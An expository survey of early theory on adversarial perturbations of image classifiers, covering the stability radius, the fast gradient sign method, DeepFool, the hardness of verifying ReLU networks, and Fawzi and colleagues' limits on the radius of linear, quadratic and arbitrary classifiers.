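# Decision-boundary curvature and the radius of adversarial stability: the early results

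## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the stability radius

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "whale" or "turtle". Small changes to an input, up to some distance, usually do not change the class it is assigned. The stability radius is the radius of the largest ball around the input inside which the assigned class stays the same. It equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie.

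Interest in the stability radius grew after 2013, when researchers found that image-recognition networks with excellent test results have very small radii. From 2015 on, Alhussein Fawzi, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, all at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, worked out limits on the radius. They also related the radius to random noise through the boundary's curvature, or how sharply it bends. Much of the geometry already appears in the simplest case, a classifier with a flat boundary.

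### Scores, boundaries and norms

An input is a vector x of d numbers; for a greyscale picture, d is the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) describes a classifier by one score function f_k(x) for each class k, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. If c is that class and j is any other, the score gap F(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is positive. The inputs with F(x) = 0 form the boundary between c and j. The decision boundary of the whole classifier consists of the parts of these pairwise boundaries where the two tied classes score higher than all the others. By convention, a change that moves an input exactly onto the boundary counts as changing the answer.

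Distance depends on the norm, the rule that turns a vector of changes into a single size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest one. The vector (3, 4) has ℓ2 norm 5, ℓ1 norm 7 and ℓ∞ norm 4. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary alters every pixel slightly when measured in ℓ∞, but may alter a single pixel a great deal when measured in ℓ1. The gap between norms also widens with dimension. A change that moves each of the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 has ℓ∞ norm 0.1 and ℓ2 norm 2.8.

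### The discovery of adversarial perturbations

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and six co-workers used numerical optimisation to find small changes to test images that made otherwise accurate networks misclassify them. The eye often could not detect these changes. A small change chosen in this way is called an adversarial perturbation. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images, which made it hard to attribute the errors to an accident of one training run. Random noise did much less harm. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, took this gap between the effects of chosen and random changes as one of the facts that a theory should explain.

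*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The argument starts from a linear score w·x, with n weights of average magnitude m, where each pixel can change by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that all n contributions push the score the same way and add up to εmn. This total grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score moves by 1. Random noise of the same size per pixel has an expected effect of zero, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

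Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that popular network designs, though not linear, come close enough. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The group's attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the training cost with respect to the input and changes each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network to 89.4%. For a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s, error rose from 1.6% to 99%. The last result is the easiest to interpret because a logistic regression's boundary is flat, so the attack finds the exact worst case.

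Linearity is therefore enough to cause the failure, but that doesn't establish that it is the cause in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the scores are exactly linear. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses significantly more regions than a path in a random direction. This refutes the literal version of the explanation. A looser version, in which slopes change often but only slightly, survives because counting regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each crossing. Fawzi and colleagues argued instead that classifiers are not flexible enough for the difficulty of their task, a claim that rests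 on limits for whole families of classifiers.

### The radius of a flat boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the radius at an input x as the size of the smallest perturbation r that changes the answer:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to answer(x + r) ≠ answer(x).

For an affine classifier, meaning a linear function plus a constant, a short argument gives the exact value. With two classes a single function suffices, the score gap f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign determines the class. Suppose f(x) is positive. The perturbation r changes the answer once w·r has lowered the score gap to zero, which requires −w·r ≥ f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what any r can achieve:

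|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Therefore ‖r‖_p must be at least f(x)/‖w‖_q. Some r always attains this value, namely one that spends its whole budget where w responds most strongly. The case of negative f(x) is the mirror image, so the radius in the ℓp norm is

Δ(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. The dual norm of w is the most the score gap can fall per unit of perturbation, so the radius is the gap divided by that norm.

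For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (3, 4), the score gap is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (0.14, 1.14) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (3, −1) |

In ℓ2, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it. In ℓ∞, the shortest change lowers both coordinates by 2.86, and in ℓ1 it changes only the second coordinate, because that coordinate has the larger weight. The ℓ∞ row is another form of the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues. The ℓ1 norm of w is mn, so changing each pixel by up to ε is enough to flip the classification once εmn reaches the score gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the same connection and calls the radius of a binary linear classifier a normalised margin.

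With more than two classes, the input can leave its region through any of several flat walls. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the exact formula for linear scores with weight vectors w_k:

Δ(x) = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

Constant terms in the scores change the gaps between them but not the form of the result. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose the winning class leads class A by 6 and class B by 10, and the corresponding weight differences have norms 2 and 5. The boundary with A is then 6/2 = 3 away and the boundary with B is 10/5 = 2 away, so the smallest perturbation that changes the label changes it to B.

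### Margin, accuracy, confidence and the true class

The stability radius is defined for a single input. Fawzi and colleagues average it over the data distribution to get one number for a classifier, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first divide each radius by the length of the input. Both averages differ from the margin of a support vector machine (SVM), which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points and which the SVM chooses its boundary to maximize. For three points at distances 1, 4 and 10 from a flat boundary, the margin is 1 and the average radius is 5. The margin of a kernel SVM differs further because the SVM first maps inputs into another space and measures distance there instead of in the original input space.

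The definition does not depend on true labels. Szegedy and co-workers had measured the smallest change that leads to a *wrong* answer, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong would count as zero. Under the definition of Fawzi and colleagues, such an input can have a large radius, which means that small changes do not correct the answer. A constant classifier gives the same answer everywhere, so it has no decision boundary and its radius is infinite at every input, although its accuracy is useless. By contrast, the logistic regression on 3s and 7s classified 98.4% of clean digits correctly, yet nearly all the digits lay within 0.25 of the boundary in ℓ∞.

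Confidence is easier to mistake for the radius, because both tend to grow as an input moves away from the boundary. But multiplying w and b by 10 in the worked example raises the score gap from 20 to 200, which increases the probability computed by a softmax or logistic output. The radius is still 4, because the denominator also grows tenfold. High confidence doesn't guarantee a large radius in trained networks either. The maxout network that failed on 89.4% of the attacked digits had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The radius may be the better signal of doubt. *RAT* (2025) used it to identify likely misclassifications and found that it outperformed the usual confidence measures on many benchmarks.

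A larger radius is desirable only if the ball contains a single true class. If a 3 can turn into a genuine 7 within distance 4, a classifier with radius 5 at that 3 misclassifies some point in the ball. Fawzi and colleagues therefore call a classifier non-robust at an input only if its radius there is at most η, a distance within which a human observer would see no change of class. The right η is unknown, and their working value is a tenth of the average ℓ2 distance from a training point to the nearest point of the other class.

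The choice of norm also matters, and Fawzi and colleagues dispute a comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ that Goodfellow presented in 2015. An ℓ2 ball of radius 3.96 around an MNIST digit can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. The attempts to change a digit's class failed within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 3.96/28 ≈ 0.14, which seemed to favour ℓ∞. But that ℓ∞ ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball and fills a vanishing share of its volume, so it was bound to contain fewer images of another class. An ℓ∞ ball with the same volume as the ℓ2 ball would allow changes of about 0.3 per pixel. Fawzi and colleagues accept that ℓ∞ is probably still the better choice for nearly binary images such as these digits. As a counterexample for other images, they constructed pictures of a basketball, a football and an umbrella that differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball contains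 all three, but the ℓ2 ball of the same volume excludes the other two.

### Why a network's radius is hard to compute

A deep network's boundary is not a single flat surface with a known equation, and finding its nearest point is a non-convex problem, so a point that is nearest among its neighbours may not be nearest overall. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces. When the set of active units is fixed, the scores are linear in the input, so a standard linear program can search that piece. The difficulty is the number of pieces, since n units can have up to 2^n on/off patterns.

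In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether some input to a ReLU network within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for every ReLU network is therefore unlikely, because it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method.

The proof builds a network out of a logical formula in 3-SAT form, a list of clauses each of which needs at least one of three conditions to be true. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the ReLU expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if a clause holds and 0 if it fails. Adding these values over n clauses gives n exactly when the whole formula holds, so finding an input with output n means solving the formula. One step remains, because network inputs can be fractions. For a small ε, the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x −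 1 + ε) equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1 within the interval from 0 to 1, so a constraint that fixes it at ε removes the fractions. (Katz and colleagues print the constraint as a range from 0 to ε, which x = 1/2 also satisfies; the exact value repairs the step.)

The radius is also hard to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true value for every network of n neurons.

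These theorems describe the worst case, and particular networks can be easier to verify. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, including the stability of some answers, because it did not have to consider the on and off cases separately for most of the ReLUs. Polynomial networks, whose decision boundaries are the zero sets of polynomials, allow another exact approach. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) compute the distance to such a boundary algebraically and measure the difficulty by the Euclidean distance degree, which counts the candidate nearest points over the complex numbers.

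For large image networks, researchers usually bound the stability radius rather than compute it exactly. An attack that changes the answer with a perturbation of length 0.5 proves that the radius is at most 0.5, because the radius is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a better search might succeed. A lower bound requires an argument that covers every point in a ball around the input. Hein and Andriushchenko gave such guarantees for individual inputs by limiting how fast the gaps between class scores can change. The upper and lower bounds can be far apart. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the radius, which makes a network look safer than it is.

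### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the affine formula again and again. For two classes and the ℓ2 norm it works as follows:

1. At the current point x_i, replace the score gap f by its tangent, the affine function with the same value and gradient there.
2. Move to the nearest point of the tangent's flat boundary, by the step r_i = −f(x_i) ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖².
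3. Repeat from the new point until the answer changes, and add up the steps.
4. Multiply the total by 1.02, because the steps often converge to the boundary itself without crossing it.

With several classes, each iteration computes the score gap and the gradient difference for every rival class, finds the class whose linearized boundary is nearest, and moves the input to that boundary. For other norms, the dual norm replaces ‖∇f‖ when choosing the nearest boundary, and the step direction changes accordingly. The two-class version is a form of Newton's method for root finding.

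A small example shows that DeepFool converges quickly but can overestimate the radius. Let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, whose boundary is an ellipse, and start at (2, 1), where f = 4. The gradient is (4, 8), so the first step is (−0.2, −0.4), of length 0.447. It leads to (1.8, 0.6), where f has fallen to 0.68. Two more steps reach (1.727, 0.504), almost on the ellipse, with a total perturbation of length 0.566. The nearest point of the ellipse is (1.665, 0.554), at distance 0.558. DeepFool has overestimated the radius by about 1.5% before the final factor of 1.02, because each step takes the shortest path from the current point to the linearized boundary and never corrects the earlier steps.

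Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. In their experiments it converged in fewer than three iterations. The table gives their average estimated radius, as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length, for MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and the large photographs of ImageNet.

| Network and data | Test error | DeepFool (time per image) | Fast gradient sign (time) | Szegedy's optimisation (time) |
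|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
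| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

All of these are upper bounds, so the smallest entry in a row is the closest to the true value. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the fast gradient sign method, which is designed to make small ℓ∞ changes and here used one ε for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images. In ℓ∞, DeepFool's lead on MNIST and CIFAR-10 shrinks to a factor of about 1.9 to 3.

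A loose bound can also mislead about whether a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned the Network in Network model on fast-gradient-sign examples and tracked its radius with both attacks. The gradient-sign estimate exaggerated the benefit and did not show a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra epoch.

DeepFool's estimates can be improved. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches a smooth boundary must be perpendicular to the boundary where they meet. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) found that DeepFool's perturbations on trained networks often aren't, and that the final point may lie well past the boundary, since the loop stops at the first point where the classifier's answer has changed. In the ellipse example, the total perturbation is about 12 degrees off the perpendicular.

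## How large the radius can be for linear and quadratic classifiers

DeepFool estimates the radius of one trained classifier. A small estimate doesn't show whether better training would have produced a larger radius. In their 2015 paper, Fawzi and colleagues looked for upper bounds on the average radius that hold for every linear or quadratic classifier, however it is trained. Their claim that low flexibility makes classifiers vulnerable is based on these bounds.

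The classifier assigns each input to one of two classes, 1 or −1, according to the sign of a function f. Every input has ℓ2 length at most M. The classes make up shares p₁ and p₋₁ of the data, and E₁ and E₋₁ are averages over each class. The risk R is the probability that the classifier mislabels an unperturbed input, and ρ is the average of the ℓ2 radius Δ(x) over the data.

### From scores to distances

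The bounds start from average scores, so they need a link between an input's score and its distance from the boundary. Assumption (A) in the paper provides this link. It requires constants τ > 0 and γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1, such that every input x satisfies

Δ(x) ≤ τ |f(x)|^γ.

An input with a score near zero must then lie near the boundary. A function that stays close to zero over a wide region without changing sign satisfies the assumption only with a very large τ, which makes the bound useless. Fawzi and colleagues cite theorems that guarantee such constants exist for all analytic functions and, with γ = 1, for piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks. Finding their values is much harder, and the paper leaves deep networks to future work.

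The general bound, Lemma 4.1, is

ρ ≤ 4^(1−γ) τ (p₁E₁[f] − p₋₁E₋₁[f] + 2‖f‖∞R)^γ,

where ‖f‖∞ is the largest absolute score that any input receives. The first two terms measure how far apart the classifier puts the average scores of the two classes. The last term allows for errors.

Let y be the true label, 1 or −1. At a correctly classified input, |f(x)| equals y·f(x). At a misclassified input, y·f(x) is negative, so |f(x)| equals y·f(x) + 2|f(x)|. The average of |f| over the data is therefore p₁E₁[f] − p₋₁E₋₁[f] plus twice the contribution of the misclassified inputs. That contribution is at most ‖f‖∞R. By Jensen's inequality, the average of |f|^γ is at most the γ-th power of the average of |f|, so this gives a bound on the average of |f|^γ too.

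Fawzi and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality separately to the correctly and incorrectly classified inputs of each class. Combining the results from these four groups multiplies their limit on the radius by 4^(1−γ). Applying the inequality once to all the data avoids this factor. The factor is 1 for linear classifiers but 2 for quadratic ones, so the published quadratic limit is twice as large as it needs to be.

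### The linear limit

For f(x) = w·x + b, the flat-boundary formula gives τ = 1/‖w‖ and γ = 1. Write m₁ and m₋₁ for the class means, the average inputs of the two classes. The general bound becomes

ρ ≤ [w·(p₁m₁ − p₋₁m₋₁) + b(p₁ − p₋₁) + 2‖f‖∞R] / ‖w‖.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first term in the bracket is at most ‖w‖ times the length of p₁m₁ − p₋₁m₋₁. The constant b can be at most M‖w‖ in size, since a larger one would give every input the same label, and so ‖f‖∞ is at most 2M‖w‖. Every term now contains ‖w‖, which cancels:

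ρ ≤ ‖p₁m₁ − p₋₁m₋₁‖ + M(|p₁ − p₋₁| + 4R).

With equal classes and b = 0, the limit tightens to ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖ + 2MR. This is Theorem 5.2.

The limit does not contain the weights, so it holds for every linear classifier with risk R. It depends only on the risk and the distance between the class means. The paper uses this distance as its measure of distinguishability for linear classifiers, meaning how far apart the two classes are for that family. The distance can be small even when individual members of the two classes look nothing alike. Photographs of cars, taken from every side and in every colour, average out to a blur, and so do photographs of aeroplanes. If the two blurs are similar, every accurate linear classifier has a small average radius. Inaccurate linear classifiers can have a large one, as the constant classifier does.

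### The quadratic limit

The quadratic classifiers in the paper have the form f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues. The absolute values of the largest and smallest eigenvalues may differ by at most a factor of K.

Here γ is ½. Suppose f(x) is positive, and let −ν be the most negative eigenvalue of A. A step of length t along the corresponding eigenvector, away from the origin, lowers the score by at least νt². A step of length √(f(x)/ν) is therefore enough to reach or cross the boundary. The same argument works for negative scores with the largest positive eigenvalue. Putting these constants into Lemma 4.1 gives Theorem 6.2:

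ρ ≤ 2√(K(‖p₁C₁ − p₋₁C₋₁‖_* + 2M²R)).

C₁ and C₋₁ are the matrices of second moments, whose entries are the class averages of x_i·x_j. ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. (The paper has M where the proof gives M², which makes no difference for inputs of length 1.) The class means no longer appear. Two classes can have the same mean and very different second moments, so even when every accurate linear classifier must have a boundary close to the data, an accurate quadratic classifier may have one farther away.

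### Images with a single line

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with square images of d pixels. Class 1 images contain one vertical line, and class −1 images contain one horizontal line. Line pixels equal 1 and background pixels equal 0. The researchers then add a small amount a to every pixel in class 1 and subtract a from every pixel in class −1. A person would sort the images by the direction of the line, but the sum of the pixels also separates them.

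A linear classifier can use only the sum. Take

f_lin(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d − 1.

The linear classifier equals √d·a on every vertical line and −√d·a on every horizontal one, so it classifies every image correctly. Its weight vector has length 1, so its radius at every image is also √d·a. With a = 0.1/√d, the radius is 0.1 whatever the size of the image. In a 50 by 50 pixel image, changing each pixel by 0.002 is enough to flip the answer.

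No linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average radius than f_lin. The vertical lines cover each pixel once, and so do the horizontal lines, so the class means differ only by the shift of 2a per pixel. Half the distance between the means is √d·a, which is the radius of f_lin. When a is zero, the means coincide and no linear classifier separates the classes.

For d = 4 the paper gives a quadratic classifier that does use direction. Let x₁ and x₂ be the left column of the image, from top to bottom, and x₃ and x₄ the right column. Then

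f_quad(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

The function equals 1 on vertical lines and −1 on horizontal ones, whatever the value of a. The factored form shows that the boundary consists of two flat pieces, x₁ = x₄ and x₂ = x₃. Every image is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 from both pieces, about seven times the linear classifier's radius. The smallest perturbation turns one line pixel and one background pixel mid-grey, which makes the line's direction ambiguous.

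The radius that f_quad attains, 1/√2, can hardly be improved. A vertical-line image and a horizontal-line image are about √2 apart, and the radii of two inputs with different answers can't add up to more than the distance between them. The published quadratic limit is about 2.2 here (for a = 0.05), three times f_quad's radius. The linear limit is exact in this example while the quadratic one is loose, and the same difference appears on real images.

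### Tests on digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues trained SVMs on two real image tasks. The first was to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in MNIST, with 2,000 training images, each shifted by a small random amount. The second was to tell aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images. All images were scaled to ℓ2 length 1. For both tasks they used increasingly flexible SVMs: linear, polynomial of degree 2 and 3, and radial basis function (RBF). An RBF score is a sum of bumps centred on training images, and narrower bumps (a smaller σ²) make the classifier more flexible. The radii are averages over the training images, estimated by numerical optimisation, so they may exceed the true values.

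| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: average radius | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. (The paper writes κ for this class distance, a letter that later work uses for curvature.)

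On the digits, the radius broadly grows with the classifier's flexibility, and the narrow RBF classifier has four times the radius of the linear one. This pattern is almost absent on the photographs, where the quadratic classifier makes far fewer errors than the linear one but has a slightly smaller radius. Fawzi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that none of these classifiers had captured what distinguishes a plane from a car.

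They also tested convolutional networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using DeepFool to measure the radius as a fraction of image length. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers with 50 feature maps each. They stopped training some of the networks early so that all three had similar errors, about 35%, and differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. Adding a second layer increased the radius significantly, while a third added little. Changing the number of feature maps in a one-layer network barely affected the radius. On ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, standard networks with 16 and 19 layers, both had a radius of 0.003 of the image length.

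The width result fits poorly with the flexibility argument. A network with more feature maps can represent more functions, so it is more flexible in the ordinary sense and should have had a larger radius. Fawzi and colleagues concede that flexibility is hard to quantify for networks. Without a measure of flexibility that is independent of the radius, the argument risks being circular, since any change that increased the radius could be called an increase in flexibility.

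### Whether low flexibility is the cause

The linear theorem is sound, and it is informative for linear classifiers that make almost no errors. The distinguishability term is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, far below the class distances. The trained linear SVMs reached 0.08 and 0.04, so better training could have improved them only a little if their errors add little to the bound.

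However, the errors raise the formal limits a great deal. The linear SVM misclassified 4.8% of its training digits and 14.5% of its training photographs. With roughly equal classes, the term 4MR raises the two limits to about 0.33 and 0.64, and the second is well above the class distance of 0.39. Most of this slack comes from the proof, which assumes that each misclassified input lies as far from the boundary as any input could. The exact contribution of the errors is 2R times the average radius of the misclassified inputs. If the misclassified photographs were 0.04 from the boundary, like the photographs as a whole, they would add about 0.01 to the limit instead of 0.58.

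The quadratic limits are much weaker. Leaving out the risk term and setting K to 1, its smallest possible value, Fawzi and colleagues get limits of 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, while the quadratic SVMs reached 0.19 and 0.03. A classifier that labels every training image correctly can't have an average radius above the class distance, which is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs, because replacing an image with its nearest neighbour from the other class changes the answer. Without its unnecessary factor of 2, Theorem 6.2 gives about 0.70 and 0.44, which is only slightly tighter for the digits and looser for the photographs.

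The theorems set a low upper limit on the radius for linear classifiers, and the method finds no comparably low limit for quadratic ones. This doesn't show that quadratic classifiers have larger radii, because the radius can fall anywhere below the limit. On the photograph task, the limit rose about fifteenfold while the radius fell. Fawzi and colleagues name two possible remedies, a more flexible family of classifiers and a better training method for the existing one. The gap between the radius of 0.03 and the quadratic limit suggests that training deserves at least as much attention as flexibility.

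The experiments measured the radius at training images, so some of the gain from flexibility in the table may not extend to other images. A classifier that gives each input the label of its closest training image has a radius at each training image of at least half the distance to the nearest image of the other class. Its average radius is therefore at least 0.36 on the digits and about 0.2 on the photographs. The figure for the photographs is more than three times that of the best SVM, and the classifier achieves it by memorising the training images. A very narrow RBF kernel behaves in much the same way. Radii at test images would have been better evidence.

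Goodfellow and colleagues instead attribute adversarial instability to excessive linearity. For linear classifiers, this is compatible with the flexibility account. Under the linearity account, many small changes add up across the pixels, while under the flexibility account, the class means lie too close together. The line images show both effects. The digit results don't distinguish the accounts either, since a polynomial SVM is both less linear and more flexible than a linear one. The accounts differ more for deep networks. These can represent very complicated functions, so the flexibility account needs the extra claim that even they are too inflexible for natural images. The DeepFool measurements on ImageNet gave this claim little support, because GoogLeNet had a smaller radius than CaffeNet despite being deeper and more accurate.

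In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) ran a cleaner test, using a task whose perfect solution is known. Their networks had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network computes a quadratic function whose boundary is an ellipsoid, so it can solve the task perfectly. It did so with 50 million training points, but with 1 million, 325 of the 500 coefficients that set the ellipsoid's shape ended up outside the range that a perfect solution allows. This second version had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but it still made errors close to ordinary points. Even when the network started from a perfect solution, adversarial errors appeared within 1,000 further training steps, because training kept lowering the average loss while the worst case got worse.

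A much more flexible network did no better than the quadratic one. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10. The quadratic network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters both stayed close to the bound during training. On this task, the error rate therefore largely determines the distance, and flexibility helps only if it lowers the error rate.

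Results for data on spheres need not apply to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary convolutional network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. So the error rate alone doesn't force MNIST classifiers to have such a small radius.

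### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), two of whom co-wrote the first paper three years earlier, extended the approach to arbitrary classifiers in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They replaced assumptions about the classifier with assumptions about the data. They assume that a smooth generator produces every image from a latent vector, a list of independent normally distributed random numbers. In the simplest version, the generator has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that a step of length t in the latent space changes the image by at most Lt.

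The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take any set of latent vectors with a given probability and add every point within distance t of it. The inequality states that the set grows least if it is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Now pick one class and suppose that no class has more than half the probability, so that the remaining classes together have at least half. Adding every point within t of them covers most of the chosen class, and at most a fraction √(π/2)·e^(−t²/2) of it lies further away. A short step in the latent space thus changes the answer for nearly every image, and smoothness keeps the change to the image small:

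P(Δ(x) ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2)·e^(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L the right-hand side is 0.83. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of a typical image, which, after scaling, is about the square root of the number of latent dimensions. With L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is a fifth of the image's length for 100 latent dimensions and a fiftieth for 10,000. The same reasoning explains why perturbations transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, the share of images on which a single small perturbation changes both answers is at most 2δ lower than before.

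The limit is exact when the generator stretches all distances equally and the classes are half-spaces in the latent space. This complicates the earlier case for flexibility, because the most stable boundary is flat in the latent space, although it may be very curved in image space. If an extremely flexible classifier divides a 100-dimensional latent space into a checkerboard, at least 87% of points lie within 0.02 of another class, compared with 1.6% for a classifier with one flat boundary through the middle.

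Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limit for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using generators with 100 latent dimensions. The table gives the value that the radius does not exceed for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the average image length. The "restricted" radius counts only perturbed images that the generator can produce.

| Data and network | Error | Restricted radius | Unrestricted radius |
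|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, limit for any classifier | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, limit for any classifier | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The SVHN rows support the flexibility argument, since deeper networks have larger unrestricted radii. The CIFAR-10 rows suggest that training affects the radius. Two Wide ResNets differ tenfold in unrestricted radius, and only the more stable one was trained on perturbed images, which made it considerably less accurate. Even the larger radius is only a fiftieth of the limit.

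In principle, the two kinds of radius need not differ much. One can modify any classifier so that it first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then classifies that image. Suppose a perturbation of length r changes the new classifier's answer on a generated image. The replacement lies within r of the perturbed input, and so within 2r of the original image. The new classifier's unrestricted radius is therefore at least half its restricted radius. This would be a large improvement for the standard CIFAR-10 networks, whose two radii differ by a factor of 20 to 30, provided the generator represents the data well and the search for the nearest image succeeds.

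### Whether real images meet the conditions

The strength of the 2018 limit depends on how smooth the generator is. A generator that covers several clearly separate classes has to change abruptly between them, which makes L large and the limit weak. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, estimated L at 27 for a single generator of MNIST digits. With that value, the limit does not restrict robustness to perturbations shorter than 3.0, a length nearly large enough to turn a 3 into a real 7.

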